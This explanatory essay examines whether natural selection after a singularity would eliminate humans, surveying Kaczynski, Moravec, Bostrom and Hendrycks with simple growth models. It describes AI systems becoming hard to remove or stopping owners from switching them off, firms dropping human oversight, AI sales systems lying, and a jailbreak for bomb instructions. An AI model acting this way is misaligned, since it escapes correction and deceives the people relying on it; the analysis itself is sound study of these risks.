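# Would a technological singularity eliminate people who are no longer useful?

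## The claim and its terms

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect natural selection to determine humanity's fate. They argue that once machines are more intelligent than people, competition between companies, armies, states and the machines themselves will favour whatever achieves the most with the resources it uses, and people will lose that competition. In their view, most people will then disappear through violence, poverty or too few births, regardless of what anyone would have preferred. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, have each set out some version of this argument.

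In the selection argument, competition pushes people out even if nobody wishes them harm and no machine has been given the wrong goal. Films about AI usually involve a machine that hates people, while many AI researchers worry about one with a badly chosen goal, which might, for example, take a town's electricity because somebody told it to maximise a factory's output. In both cases, a machine with better aims would be safe. The selection argument works differently. Suppose the owner of one shipping company automates her fleet, while the owner of another keeps his crews out of loyalty, pays more for every voyage and goes bankrupt within a few years. The only ships left then sail without sailors, though neither owner wished sailors harm and one tried to protect them.

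The same reasoning applies to benevolent AI systems. A system that spends some of its resources on looking after people has less left for its own growth than one that spends nothing on them. If competition is close enough for that difference to matter, the good intentions of one system or one owner will not save anybody. It is unclear whether competition is that close. A shipowner with a monopoly can stay loyal to his crew for as long as he likes, and so can every shipowner in a country whose law requires a crew on board.

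### The singularity

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician Irving John Good imagined a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one than people can, the better machine could improve on that, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good opened the paper by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the end of the century. He added that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

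The loop produces an explosion only if each improvement leads to enough further ones. Suppose each improvement in a machine's design makes possible, on average, *r* further improvements of the same size. After *n* rounds the total is 1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ. If *r* is 0.5, the total never reaches 2 and progress slows toward a stop. If *r* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until physical limits or a shortage of materials stop it. Good's conclusion requires *r* to stay high long enough for machines to far surpass human intelligence, which his definition does not guarantee.

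A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machines more intelligent than people drive technical progress faster than people can follow or control. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge helped popularize the term in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He noted that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection can work, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try out possibilities in their heads. By analogy, he argued, machines that ran such trials at far higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

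Vinge thought that bans would fail because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, and a country that abstains lets another get there first. He expected built-in safety rules to fail too, because rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able, and competition would favour the unrestricted model. These arguments explain why people would build dangerous machines, but Vinge left open what would happen to people afterwards. He listed extinction as one of several possibilities and held that people could still influence the outcome through the conditions they set at the start.

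By 2026 people were using "singularity" more loosely. In July Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, said that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, read this as a claim more about the word than about any new capability, and found that other executives used the word for different positions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, told finance officials in Bangkok in October that the singularity was here. He pointed to AI's marked improvement on hard scientific problems and its early contributions to research, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). That does not meet Vinge's definition, because even a very fast research assistant can leave people in charge.

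Measurements from November 2026 fit this more modest description. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks with internal data at Anthropic. On the company's own index of test scores, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI help with the research and found that people still controlled it. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Two weeks later METR updated its best-known measure, the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human if a model can complete it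 half the time. In the original series the time horizon had doubled about every four months. The update showed continued exponential gains in some capabilities, but when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates from company data that models reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about nine minutes in Google's own work and sixteen in OpenAI's, which makes estimates based on test scores 41 and 33 times too long. Naam and METR disagree about how fast AI is improving, but neither describes a singularity that has already happened, and the selection argument concerns what would follow if one did.

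### Natural selection

Natural selection is the change in a population that follows when things vary, pass on their traits, and spread at different rates because of those traits. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave what the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most cited summary of the conditions:

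1. Variation: the members of the population differ from one another.
2. Differential spread: members with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how well they survive and reproduce.

Selection stops if any one of these conditions is missing. If all copies are identical, there are no differences to select among. If traits make no difference to survival or reproduction, only luck changes the mix of traits. If parents do not pass their traits on, a successful parent's advantage ends when it dies.

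The list of conditions does not mention genes. Lewontin points out that inheritance can be cultural, and that anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, from molecules to whole species. The theory can therefore apply to companies or computer programs, but only if they meet the conditions. Lewontin complained that biologists readily accepted selection among units other than individual organisms with almost no direct evidence for it. The same complaint would be fair against anyone who assumes, without checking, that a population of machines meets the three conditions.

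Selection does not require scarcity either. Lewontin's example is a pair of bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use. If they start in equal numbers, and one divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, then after ten hours the faster strain has doubled 30 times and the slower one 20 times. The faster strain now outnumbers the slower by 1,024 to 1, and the slower strain's share has dropped from a half to about a tenth of one per cent. Selection has been severe, yet no cell has died and the slower strain has grown a millionfold. Its numbers start to fall only when the broth runs short. An argument that people will die because machines will outgrow them therefore has to show that something people need will run short.

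Fitness is the rate at which a thing survives and spreads in a given environment, and it depends as much on the environment as on the thing. Lewontin describes experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA molecules copy themselves in a test tube. In the presence of a chemical that interferes with copying, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant's advantage depended entirely on the chemical.

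### Fitness and usefulness

Fitness is a rate of survival and spread, and something can be very fit without doing anyone any good. A computer virus that copies itself onto a million machines is very fit. If it steals passwords, it is useful to its author but not to the machines' owners, who supply its electricity. Biology has many such cases. In some fruit flies, certain chromosomes spread because they get into more than their fair share of sperm or eggs, although flies that carry two copies may breed poorly. Cancer cells multiply faster than the healthy cells around them and crowd them out, ruining the body they all depend on.

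Usefulness is what someone or something contributes to a particular beneficiary, compared with the resources needed to maintain them. The beneficiary always has to be named, because a retired woman who looks after her grandchildren is of no use to an employer but of great use to her daughter. Suppose a clerk does work worth $200 a day to an insurance company and costs it $150. If software becomes able to do the same work for $5, the company loses money by paying her any more than that, even though she is as skilled as before. Her upkeep, meaning the resources that keep her alive, has not fallen with the price of her work.

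Usefulness can also exist without fitness. Farmers have long prized mules, which are almost always sterile and exist only because people keep crossing horses with donkeys. Usefulness generally helps a thing survive and spread only where whoever controls the food, money or electricity gives more of it to the things that serve them. Anyone who expects selection to remove useless people is assuming this will happen, and needs to explain who the controllers are and why they would cut off everyone who does not serve them, since parents, for example, provide for children who do not serve them.

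### Four outcomes

Discussions of the singularity tend to conflate several ways people could lose to machines. Within a few pages, Vinge moves from technological unemployment to extinction, and to a remark he credits to the engineer Eric Drexler that governments might decide they no longer need citizens. Losing work, losing power, holding a smaller share of the world and dying are different outcomes, and each can happen without the next.

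People lose work when nobody will pay them enough to live on for their labour. People without paid work can still have political power. Pensioners, for example, are the voters politicians in many democracies least like to offend. Disempowerment means losing influence over the economy, the state and the future. An heir under court-ordered guardianship may own an entire estate but has no say over it. A whole population could similarly live in comfort while machines made the decisions.

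A smaller share means that people hold a smaller fraction of the world's resources than before. Britain produces a much smaller fraction of the world's output than it did in 1870, but the average Briton is several times richer. If *N* people hold a share *s* of total resources *R*, divide it evenly, and each need upkeep *u*, all of them can live as long as *sR* is at least *Nu*. If machines multiplied *R* a hundredfold while the human share fell from 100% to 2%, people would hold twice as much as they do now. Whether everyone could live on that depends on what *R* consists of. Machines could multiply the supply of manufactured goods many times over, but the Earth's farmland and the sunlight that falls on it will hardly grow at all. A 2% share of those would feed far fewer people than are alive today.

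The argument's conclusion requires death on a large scale. A cull is a large fall in the human population caused by selection, whether through killing, deprivation or fewer births. Deprivation means people die for lack of food, shelter or medicine because the resources have gone elsewhere, and it requires no hostility from anyone. Fewer births require no early deaths. If every generation were half the size of the one before, a population of eight billion would shrink to fewer than ten million in ten generations, though everyone might live to old age. Most people would judge that very differently from a massacre, and it would leave about three centuries in which to change course.

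## The argument as Kaczynski, Moravec and Bostrom made it

Kaczynski (2016) gave the fullest statement of the selection argument in *The techies' wet-dreams*, a section of his book *Anti-Tech Revolution*. He criticized technologists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to survive for centuries in repaired bodies, as hybrids of human and machine, or as minds copied into computers. He granted for the sake of argument that all of this would become technically possible, and asked why anyone would go to the trouble of keeping these people alive. Kaczynski was a convicted murderer who killed three people and wounded 23 with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995. His argument about selection does not depend on his call for a revolution against technology.

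He calls the competitors self-propagating systems, meaning anything that tends to promote its own survival and spread, such as an organism, a company or a state. His argument comes down to five premises:

1. Self-propagating systems compete, and natural selection favours those that put their own survival and spread first.
2. Machines will come to give these systems better value for their upkeep than people do.
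3. Systems maintain people only while doing so pays.
4. Systems eliminate the people they no longer maintain, either abruptly or in stages.
5. No collective decision can prevent this.

Kaczynski concludes that people will disappear, including the rich and powerful who expect the machines to serve them.

### Kaczynski's case for the premises

Premise 1 applies natural selection to organisations. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the relevant passages in his Overcoming Bias post *Kaczynski's Collapse Theory*. In them, Kaczynski argues that self-propagating systems will arise in any sufficiently rich environment, and that those seeking short-term advantage will crowd out those that devote resources to distant dangers. As evidence that organisations rarely act out of kindness, he says that together they could probably feed, house and protect everyone alive, yet billions of people lack adequate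 food, safety or medical care. He dismisses the exceptions as insignificant. But an organisation can be selfish without having inherited its selfishness from a more successful parent, so this evidence does not show that states and companies meet Lewontin's conditions for selection.

The case for premise 2 rests on running costs. People need food, clothing, housing, education, entertainment, discipline and medical care, and they sleep much of the time, while a machine can work continuously except when it needs repair. Suppose a surveyor earns a mining company $300 a day and costs it $100, so that each dollar spent on her returns $3. If a drone also earns $300 but costs $30, each dollar spent on it returns $10. Kaczynski expects the company to choose the drone, even though the surveyor is still profitable. But a company that could afford both would keep both, so she loses her place only if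 the money, land or energy that supports her could go to another machine instead.

According to Kaczynski, the machines would only have to make better technical decisions than people about how the dominant organisations can survive and spread in the short term. They would not need general intelligence, and they could do without art, conversation or tact, which would be useless once people were gone. He doubted that powerful organisations would ever want a machine with general intelligence, and said his argument would hold even if nobody built one. The argument therefore does not strictly require a singularity. But it skips over the transition. Tact would become useless only after people had been eliminated, so its uselessness cannot help explain their elimination. Until then, people are customers, voters and soldiers, and an organisation that cannot understand them will lose to one that can.

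Kaczynski himself raises an obvious objection to premise 3. Governments, companies and unions already look after many people who are of no use to them, such as the very old, the severely disabled and prisoners serving life sentences. He answers that these organisations still need most people, and that most people would turn against an organisation that treated the helpless cruelly. He attributes this partly to compassion, which he traces to hunter-gatherer bands that did better when their members helped one another, but more to self-interest, since a worker who sees old people abandoned knows that she will be old one day. On this account, the useful majority protects the useless minority, so the protection ends when nobody is useful any more. He thought cuts to pensions and benefits showed that this protection was already weakening.

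If he is right, the protection would last a long time. Suppose machines made 1% of the population useless each year. Useful people would remain a majority for about fifty years, and could use that time to set up pension funds, property rights and laws to protect themselves later. Premise 3 is dangerous only if such arrangements would fail once the people who made them were no longer useful.

Kaczynski hardly argues for premise 4. An organisation that gains nothing by looking after people has a reason to stop, but that does not give it a reason to get rid of them. Selection would favour organisations that eliminate people only if people's mere survival put them at a disadvantage, for example by occupying land that a machine could put to better use. Kaczynski says that elimination may come in stages to reduce the risk of rebellion, so he concedes that people would still have some power to hurt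 these organisations after ceasing to be useful to them. He does not say whether people would be eliminated through killing, deprivation or fewer births. An organisation trying to avoid a revolt would have good reason to prefer fewer births.

In *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019), the philosopher Ole Martin Moen finds two reasons for premise 5 in Kaczynski's book. First, steering a society would require predicting it, and Kaczynski argues that no society can predict its own behaviour for long, because small events can have enormous consequences. Second, restraint puts those who practise it at a disadvantage. A country that gives up oil on principle leaves more oil for its rivals. A treaty that bound every country would remove this disadvantage, but Kaczynski thinks selection guarantees that organisations will not sacrifice a competitive advantage for the common good. Premise 5 therefore relies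 heavily on premise 1. If selection among organisations is weak, some of them can keep such a bargain and still survive.

Another of Kaczynski's arguments would apply even to people who stayed useful. About 99.9% of all species that ever lived are extinct, and he expects nearly all hybrids, uploaded minds and machines to die out too. He thinks they will die out faster than animal species did because technology changes their surroundings faster, although he admits in a note that he has no explicit authority for the claim that rapid change speeds up extinction in nature. We can infer little from the 99.9% figure about how soon anything will die out. If every species lasted exactly four million years before another replaced it, 99.9% of all species would be extinct after four billion years, roughly the age of life on Earth.

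### Collapse, elimination and Kaczynski's critics

*Anti-Tech Revolution* also contains a theory of collapse, which is easy to confuse with the argument about elimination. According to this theory, modern transport and communications produce a few tightly connected global organisations. They compete for immediate power and neglect rare disasters, because preparing for them would put an organisation behind its rivals. Eventually they wreck the whole system and kill most complex life, including people. Kaczynski wants to bring industrial society down before then, while some people could still survive its fall.

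Hanson rejects the theory in Overcoming Bias. He points out that most large organisations spend heavily to prepare for rare disasters, and that the world economy has been connected for centuries without ever halving. By his reckoning, a total collapse would take at least thirty halvings, which would divide the economy by about a billion. He knows of nobody who has tested the theory on small systems of competitors, though he thinks that should be easy.

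These objections don't refute the elimination argument, because Kaczynski introduces it by supposing that he is wrong about collapse and that technological civilisation survives indefinitely. In an elimination, people die while the organisations that fed them prosper without them, rather than because those organisations have failed, as in a collapse. If Hanson is right that a collapse is unlikely, there is more reason to worry about elimination.

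Hanson's point about disasters weakens premise 1, on which both arguments rely. If states pay for flood barriers that they may not need for decades, selection has not eliminated all their spending that brings no quick return, and some states may be able to afford useless people too. Kaczynski could reply that a flood barrier eventually protects the state that built it, whereas supporting a useless person never brings the state any return.

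Hanson does agree with Kaczynski that people have little control over the course of history, because coordination on the largest scales is hard and long-term consequences are difficult to estimate. He also credits Kaczynski with noticing that futurists who plan to live for a thousand years too easily assume that a competitive, fast-changing world will still need them.

Moen concentrates on Kaczynski's values. Kaczynski counts the harms of technology and ignores its benefits, such as average life expectancy more than doubling since the late eighteenth century. He says that people in pre-industrial societies could accept disease stoically, but he does not accept that modern people can bear their troubles in the same way. Moen concludes that Kaczynski's case against industrial society rests on an unstated ethical theory under which technology can do almost no good. This is a serious objection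 to Kaczynski's call for revolution, but it does not affect the five premises, which are claims about what will happen, not about whether it would be bad.

Another of Moen's criticisms does affect them. Kaczynski allows industrial society only two futures. Either humanity dies out or, as he described in his 1995 manifesto, people live like domestic animals, with their physical needs met but their freedom gone. Moen finds no argument for excluding every other future, and thinks such confidence fits badly with Kaczynski's view that societies cannot predict their own behaviour. Kaczynski might answer that long-run results can be predictable even when single events are not, as when a casino predicts its takings for the year without being able to predict the next spin of the roulette wheel. But selection among organisations would then have to be about as regular as a roulette wheel. In the domestic-animal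 future, people lose power but survive, so in 1995 Kaczynski himself did not think that superior machines had to eliminate people.

Moen accepts part of premise 5. He agrees that technological development resembles an arms race, in which groups adopt new tools before anyone can regulate them properly. He finds the remedies that Bostrom and others propose, such as stronger institutions and closer international cooperation, far more promising than Kaczynski's.

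### Moravec's long retirement

Moravec's version, in *Robot* (1999), was economic. He argued that robot industries would bid up the price of necessities until people could not afford them, and that government could slow the process. He also predicted that robots would surpass people in business, science and the arts, according to Case's review *Progress in Robotics* (2000). Case found little support for such claims in the history of AI up to then.

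A hectare of farmland might feed ten people who can together pay at most $20,000 a year for its crops. If a robot company can earn $50,000 a year by covering the hectare with solar panels, it will outbid them, and they will go hungry even if their incomes have not fallen. The company need not know that they exist. If the ten people own the hectare, however, they can refuse to sell it and keep eating, so the market alone threatens people without property first.

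In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) described how government could hold this process back. He expected robots with roughly human reasoning between 2030 and 2040. As they took over production, wealth would accumulate with the companies' owners, and everyone else would vote to change the system. The United States could change it through social security, by taxing robot companies and gradually lowering the retirement age until people drew a pension almost from birth. He compared the result to Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where oil money and foreign workers already supported citizens in comfort. Robots would have no vote, and their makers would build the law into their motives. Law-abiding companies would act together to suppress outlaws.

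Moravec thus accepts premises 1 and 2 but rejects premise 3 as long as people control the government, because taxes force companies to support people who do no work for them. Competition still limits how much people can demand. He expects that if a community taxes its robot companies too heavily, they will leave and the community will lose the revenue.

He also expected companies to put large and dangerous research projects in space, where taxes would be low and energy plentiful. If the parent company on Earth then failed, its research division would carry on alone, free to rewrite the laws built into it. Elon University records that he called these abandoned divisions "superintelligent wildlife". They would compete for matter and energy, and Moravec thought that any that fell behind would probably be eaten. The same fate might be routine for people who stayed on Earth too long before turning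 themselves into machines. He expected some decency to survive, because beings with long memories would prefer trustworthy partners, but a good reputation mainly protects those who have something to trade. In 1995 he described a shell of competing robots spreading towards Earth and said, "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions", according to Elon University. He therefore also accepts premises 4 and 5 for the long run.

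Some of Moravec's readers looked for ways people might survive. In May 2000 the cryptographer Hal Finney noted that some species have hardly changed in hundreds of millions of years, and suggested that there might be a niche for beings who refuse to change. Hanson (2000) quoted him in a mailing-list post, *Re: Moravec article available*, and replied that very few of the species alive 400 million years ago are still around, so the chance of reaching such a niche may be small. Unlike those species, people can try to create a niche by law, and Moravec's pensions are an attempt to do so.

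### Joy's warning

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought both Kaczynski and Moravec to a wide audience in April 2000 with an essay in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Moen notes that Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. Joy also expected machines to surpass people, and feared that research could gain a momentum nobody controlled. But he was less concerned with selection than with the risk that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules) would give small groups the means to destroy humanity, by accident or on purpose. He also rejected premise 5, since he urged scientists to refuse work on the most dangerous technologies.

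Brown and Duguid answered Joy in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2001) by recalling the 1950s, when enthusiasts expected a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. Neither happened. They thought Joy had looked at the technology and neglected the society around it. The same criticism applies to Kaczynski's premise 5, which leaves little room for governments or citizens to act. But the history of one technology is weak evidence about the next, and a nuclear war could still happen.

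### Bostrom's two scenarios

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) asked whether competition would preserve what makes life worth living, even if intelligence and wealth kept growing. In his first scenario, minds running on computers pay others to do more and more of their thinking. Such a mind might buy its arithmetic from a specialist company, then its use of language, and finally its decisions about its own life. A mind that kept doing these things for itself, as some people grow their own vegetables for pleasure, would be less efficient than its competitors, and they would eventually displace it. The result could be an economy far richer and more complex than today's, but with no conscious beings in it.

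In the second scenario, the workers are conscious but do nothing except work. Humour, love, games and art may have helped people's ancestors survive, but Bostrom sees no guarantee that they will continue to help. They might survive because showy and apparently useless behaviour can advertise strength or wealth, as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom replies that better ways of checking strength and wealth may make such displays unnecessary. Even today, a professional lender relies more on bank statements than on an expensive watch.

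Both scenarios become more likely if minds can copy themselves. Average incomes have risen over the past two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population, which Bostrom attributes partly to small families and the years children take to grow up. A mind on a computer could produce an adult copy almost at once. If the economy doubled every year while the number of such minds doubled every month, after a year there would be 4,096 times as many minds in an economy only twice as large, and the average income would have fallen to 1/2,048 of what it was. No government could then guarantee everyone a decent income. Moravec's pensions avoid the problem because anyone who wants to become a machine of unlimited power must leave Earth and give up the pension and the vote.

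Bostrom thinks that minds that keep their consciousness and leisure could lose the competition in two ways. They could die out, or they could survive, perhaps with no drop in numbers, while their share of the world's wealth shrinks. He would regard even the second outcome as a disaster, because resources that could have supported worthwhile lives would go to other uses. He also doubts that the losers could protect their property forever.

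He does not think they would inevitably die out, though. When two species compete for the same niche, ecologists generally expect the less efficient one to disappear, but intelligent beings can form alliances. Some of the less efficient minds might join the winning side in return for a permanent guarantee of safety. This directly challenges premise 4, because a group can survive after it stops being useful if it made a binding agreement while it still had something to offer.

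Bostrom treats premise 1 as a serious possibility. In his version of premise 2, the luxuries are consciousness and leisure, while Kaczynski's are food and sleep. He partly accepts premise 5. One country acting alone would fall behind its rivals if it protected these luxuries, but a singleton, meaning a single decision-making agency at the highest level, could protect them everywhere. Bostrom found no strong reason for or against treating either scenario as the default, and he wrote the paper to weaken confidence that evolution leads to good outcomes.

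### Welcoming the successors

Some writers, including Moravec, accept much of this argument and are content with its conclusion. In his book *Mind Children*, he wrote that human DNA would no longer be needed once machines could carry on human culture without people. He did not regret this, and thought of intelligent machines as "children of our minds" that would share people's goals and values, according to The Futurist (1999). The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also welcomes machines succeeding people. On this view, humanity is like a parent who will die but whose children will carry on.

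The comparison works only if the children turn out well, and selection does not ensure that they will, since benevolence can be a handicap in close competition. Winning does not make the winners better either. Bostrom points out that a plague that killed every mammal would be fitter than mammals, but nobody would call that a good outcome. How the succession happens also matters. Parents hope that their children will outlive them, but few would agree to starve so that the children could inherit sooner.

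## When AI systems are subject to natural selection

Kaczynski applied premise 1 to companies and states without checking whether they meet Lewontin's three conditions. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, applied it to AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) and did check the conditions. The paper argues that natural selection may come to dominate the development of AI, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems will be selfish. Some developers might build kinder systems, but others would build less kind ones and win the market.

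Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behaviour that spreads a thing's own traits, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour requires no malice. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered because the mother will then mate sooner, so a gene for sparing all cubs would not last long. Hendrycks also says that an AI system often behaves selfishly when it takes over a task and leaves somebody without a job, a standard that would make a mechanical loom selfish too. The term covers both cheap products and machines that stop their owners from switching them off, but evidence that competition produces the former is not evidence that it produces the latter.

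### From the three conditions to selfish machines

Hendrycks thinks AI systems easily meet the three conditions. They will vary, because a bank, an army and a household want different things, and some users will set looser limits than others. One company might tell its system not to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells it not to get caught. Traits will pass from one system to the next, because developers copy, adjust and imitate what already works. They reuse earlier designs and data even when they train a model from scratch. Some systems will also spread faster than others. This has already happened with web browsers. Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer in 2022 in favour of Edge, which runs on the same technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design now spreads through Edge too.

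The conditions for natural selection are so easy to meet that songs and tinned soups probably meet them too. Hendrycks expects selection among AI systems to be dangerous because of pressure from competing companies and armies. For example, a company might first let an AI system draft advertisements and check every one. After a year without mistakes, the checks look like a waste of money, so the company drops them. Later it gives the system vaguer instructions, a bank account and the authority to hire and fire. A rival that keeps people in charge has higher costs and makes decisions more slowly. Armies face the same choice, but they risk defeat rather than bankruptcy.

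He sees the trend in the history of AI. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion using explicit rules that engineers could read. Twenty years later, AlphaZero learned its own way of playing from millions of games against itself. Large language models acquired abilities their developers had not planned, and users soon got ChatGPT to explain how to build a bomb. Each step made the systems more capable and harder to inspect. But a system can be hard to inspect without being selfish. AlphaZero is harder to inspect than Deep Blue, and it still only plays board games.

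Selection can favor selfish AI systems because a system can survive its users' decisions by being useful, by merely seeming useful, or by being hard to remove. Suppose a company has two equally good accounting programs, one of which also runs the payroll, the tax returns and the door locks. When the budget shrinks, the manager cancels the other one. If developers then copy the surviving program, the next generation will be harder to remove, even though no person or program aimed for that. Hendrycks expects such changes to accumulate quickly because AI systems could produce new generations in minutes, while people need about twenty years to raise a working adult.

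Natural selection also produces altruism. Vampire bats, for example, feed blood to hungry members of their group. Hendrycks considers the main explanations for this and doubts that any of them would protect people:

- Reciprocity works while both sides have something to offer, and people may eventually have nothing that machines need. This is close to Kaczynski's reason for expecting care of the useless to end.
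- Kinship favours relatives. People are much more closely related to cows than to any AI system, and few people would want machines to treat them as people treat cows.
- Competition between groups rewards cooperation inside each group, but a group of machines and people would lose to a group of machines alone if the people added nothing.
- Moral reasoning would help only if there are moral truths, if those truths are good for people, and if machines act on them. A machine that wanted to maximise happiness might decide to replace people with something that needs less space and energy.

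Hendrycks does not treat the outcome as inevitable. He writes that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competition, and he hopes that several imperfect safeguards together would work better than any one alone.

### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen thought Hendrycks's argument was far too loose to support its conclusion. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* he noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and asked why no formal model supported that figure when biology and economics have many such models. He wanted any model to include people's choices. He argued that, at least early on, people will copy and recommend the systems that please them, and he doubted that most employers are looking for ruthless assistants.

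Cowen also wanted it to include contracts. Economists have long studied how a principal, such as the owner of a restaurant chain, can get good work from an agent she cannot watch, such as the manager of a distant branch. If the manager pays a fixed fee and keeps the remaining profit, he has every reason to run the branch well, provided he does not mind the risk. Cowen thinks people could make similar arrangements with AI systems for a while, and that people would stop investing in systems that shirked completely. Such an arrangement requires a reward that people can withhold. For an AI system, this may be little more than continued use, so the contracts, like the recommendations, depend on people deciding which systems to keep.

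### Falling shares and falling numbers

The usual starting point for a model of this kind is the replicator equation, which describes how selection changes the make-up of a population. A type's share rises if it grows faster than the population's average and falls if it grows more slowly. If *xᵢ* is the share of type *i*, *fᵢ* its growth rate, and *f̄* the average growth rate, weighted by the shares, then

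d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *xᵢ*(*fᵢ* − *f̄*).

If there are only two types and the first has share *x*, this becomes d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*f*₁ − *f*₂). The share changes slowly when either type is rare, because *x*(1 − *x*) is then close to zero, and fastest when the two types are equally common.

Suppose firms run by AI start with 1% of an economy's output and grow 30% a year, while all other firms grow 3%. In yearly steps, the new share is the old share times the type's own growth factor, divided by the average growth factor. The average factor in the first year is 0.01 × 1.30 + 0.99 × 1.03 = 1.0327, so the AI-run share rises from 1% to 0.01 × 1.30 / 1.0327, or about 1.26%. If total output starts at 100, the following decades look like this:

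| Year | Output of AI-run firms | Output of other firms | AI-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 10 | 14 | 133 | 9% |
| 20 | 190 | 179 | 52% |
| 30 | 2,620 | 240 | 92% |
| 40 | 36,119 | 323 | 99% |

After about 20 years, the AI-run firms produce more than half of all output, and the other firms' output has grown by about 80%. After 40 years, the other firms make up less than 1% of the economy, though they produce more than three times as much as they did at the start.

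The losing firms' share of output can fall whether their output is growing or shrinking. Suppose the other firms shrink by 5% a year and the AI-run firms grow by 19.9%. The ratio between the two growth factors is the same as before, so the last column of the table does not change, but after 20 years the other firms have lost almost two thirds of their output. As with Lewontin's slower bacteria, a falling share does not have to mean falling numbers. A shortage would make the numbers fall too, but the replicator equation leaves it out. Output also doesn't measure how people fare. If pension funds own the AI-run firms, pensioners can gain when those firms outgrow the others, even if the firms employ nobody.

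The equation can account for Cowen's point about human choice. Suppose considerate systems grow 25% a year, and ruthless ones would grow 30% if customers didn't care. If customers dislike ruthlessness enough to cut that 30% to 20%, the considerate systems take over. Either kind can win, depending on what customers notice and what they will pay for. Researchers have begun to test this in experiments with AI agents, and Lo and Zhao have modelled AI and human populations that depend on each other.

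*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) describes a more elaborate model with three kinds of evolution. In Darwinian evolution, selection acts on existing variants. In Lamarckian evolution, later AI systems inherit what earlier ones learned. In agent-directed evolution, AI agents control the direction of the search for improvements. Hendrycks's examples of lions and cuckoos come from Darwinian evolution, and it is unclear how well they apply to the other two.

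### Breeding and blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that they will therefore be selfish. Dogs meet the conditions too, because their behaviour varies, puppies inherit it, and some dogs leave more puppies than others. But breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, so many breeds are now meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, and then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses the winners.

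They describe the difference with Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space. Godfrey-Smith treats evolution by natural selection as a matter of degree and places populations along several dimensions, so that some are textbook cases and others marginal ones. One dimension is how faithfully offspring copy their parents. Another is how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. A third is how smooth the fitness landscape is. The landscape is like a map where each point is a possible design and its height is that design's fitness. Evolution by small steps can climb a gentle hill on this map but may get stuck below a cliff.

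AI systems differ from wild animals on several such dimensions. An AI company can borrow ideas from any competitor, whereas a gazelle inherits only from its two parents. Engineers can also redesign a system from scratch, while most genetic changes are small. Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension is how far intelligent agents direct the process, especially by choosing which variants survive. They use biologists' usual test of domestication, which is whether people control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated as long as people decide which models to build, copy, release and withdraw.

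The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites in support of his three conditions, shows how much a breeder can do. It splits the change in the average value of a trait, *z̄*, into two parts:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

Here *w* is the number of copies that each system leaves, and *w̄* is its average. The first part is selection, which raises the average of the trait if systems with more of it leave more copies. The second part is how the trait changes between parent and offspring. Suppose one sales system lies to 10% of customers and another to 30%, and the second leaves twice as many copies. Selection raises the average from 20% to about 23%. If the developer then retrains every copy to lie half as often, the average falls to about 12%, even though selection favoured lying. But developers can only train away the lies they detect.

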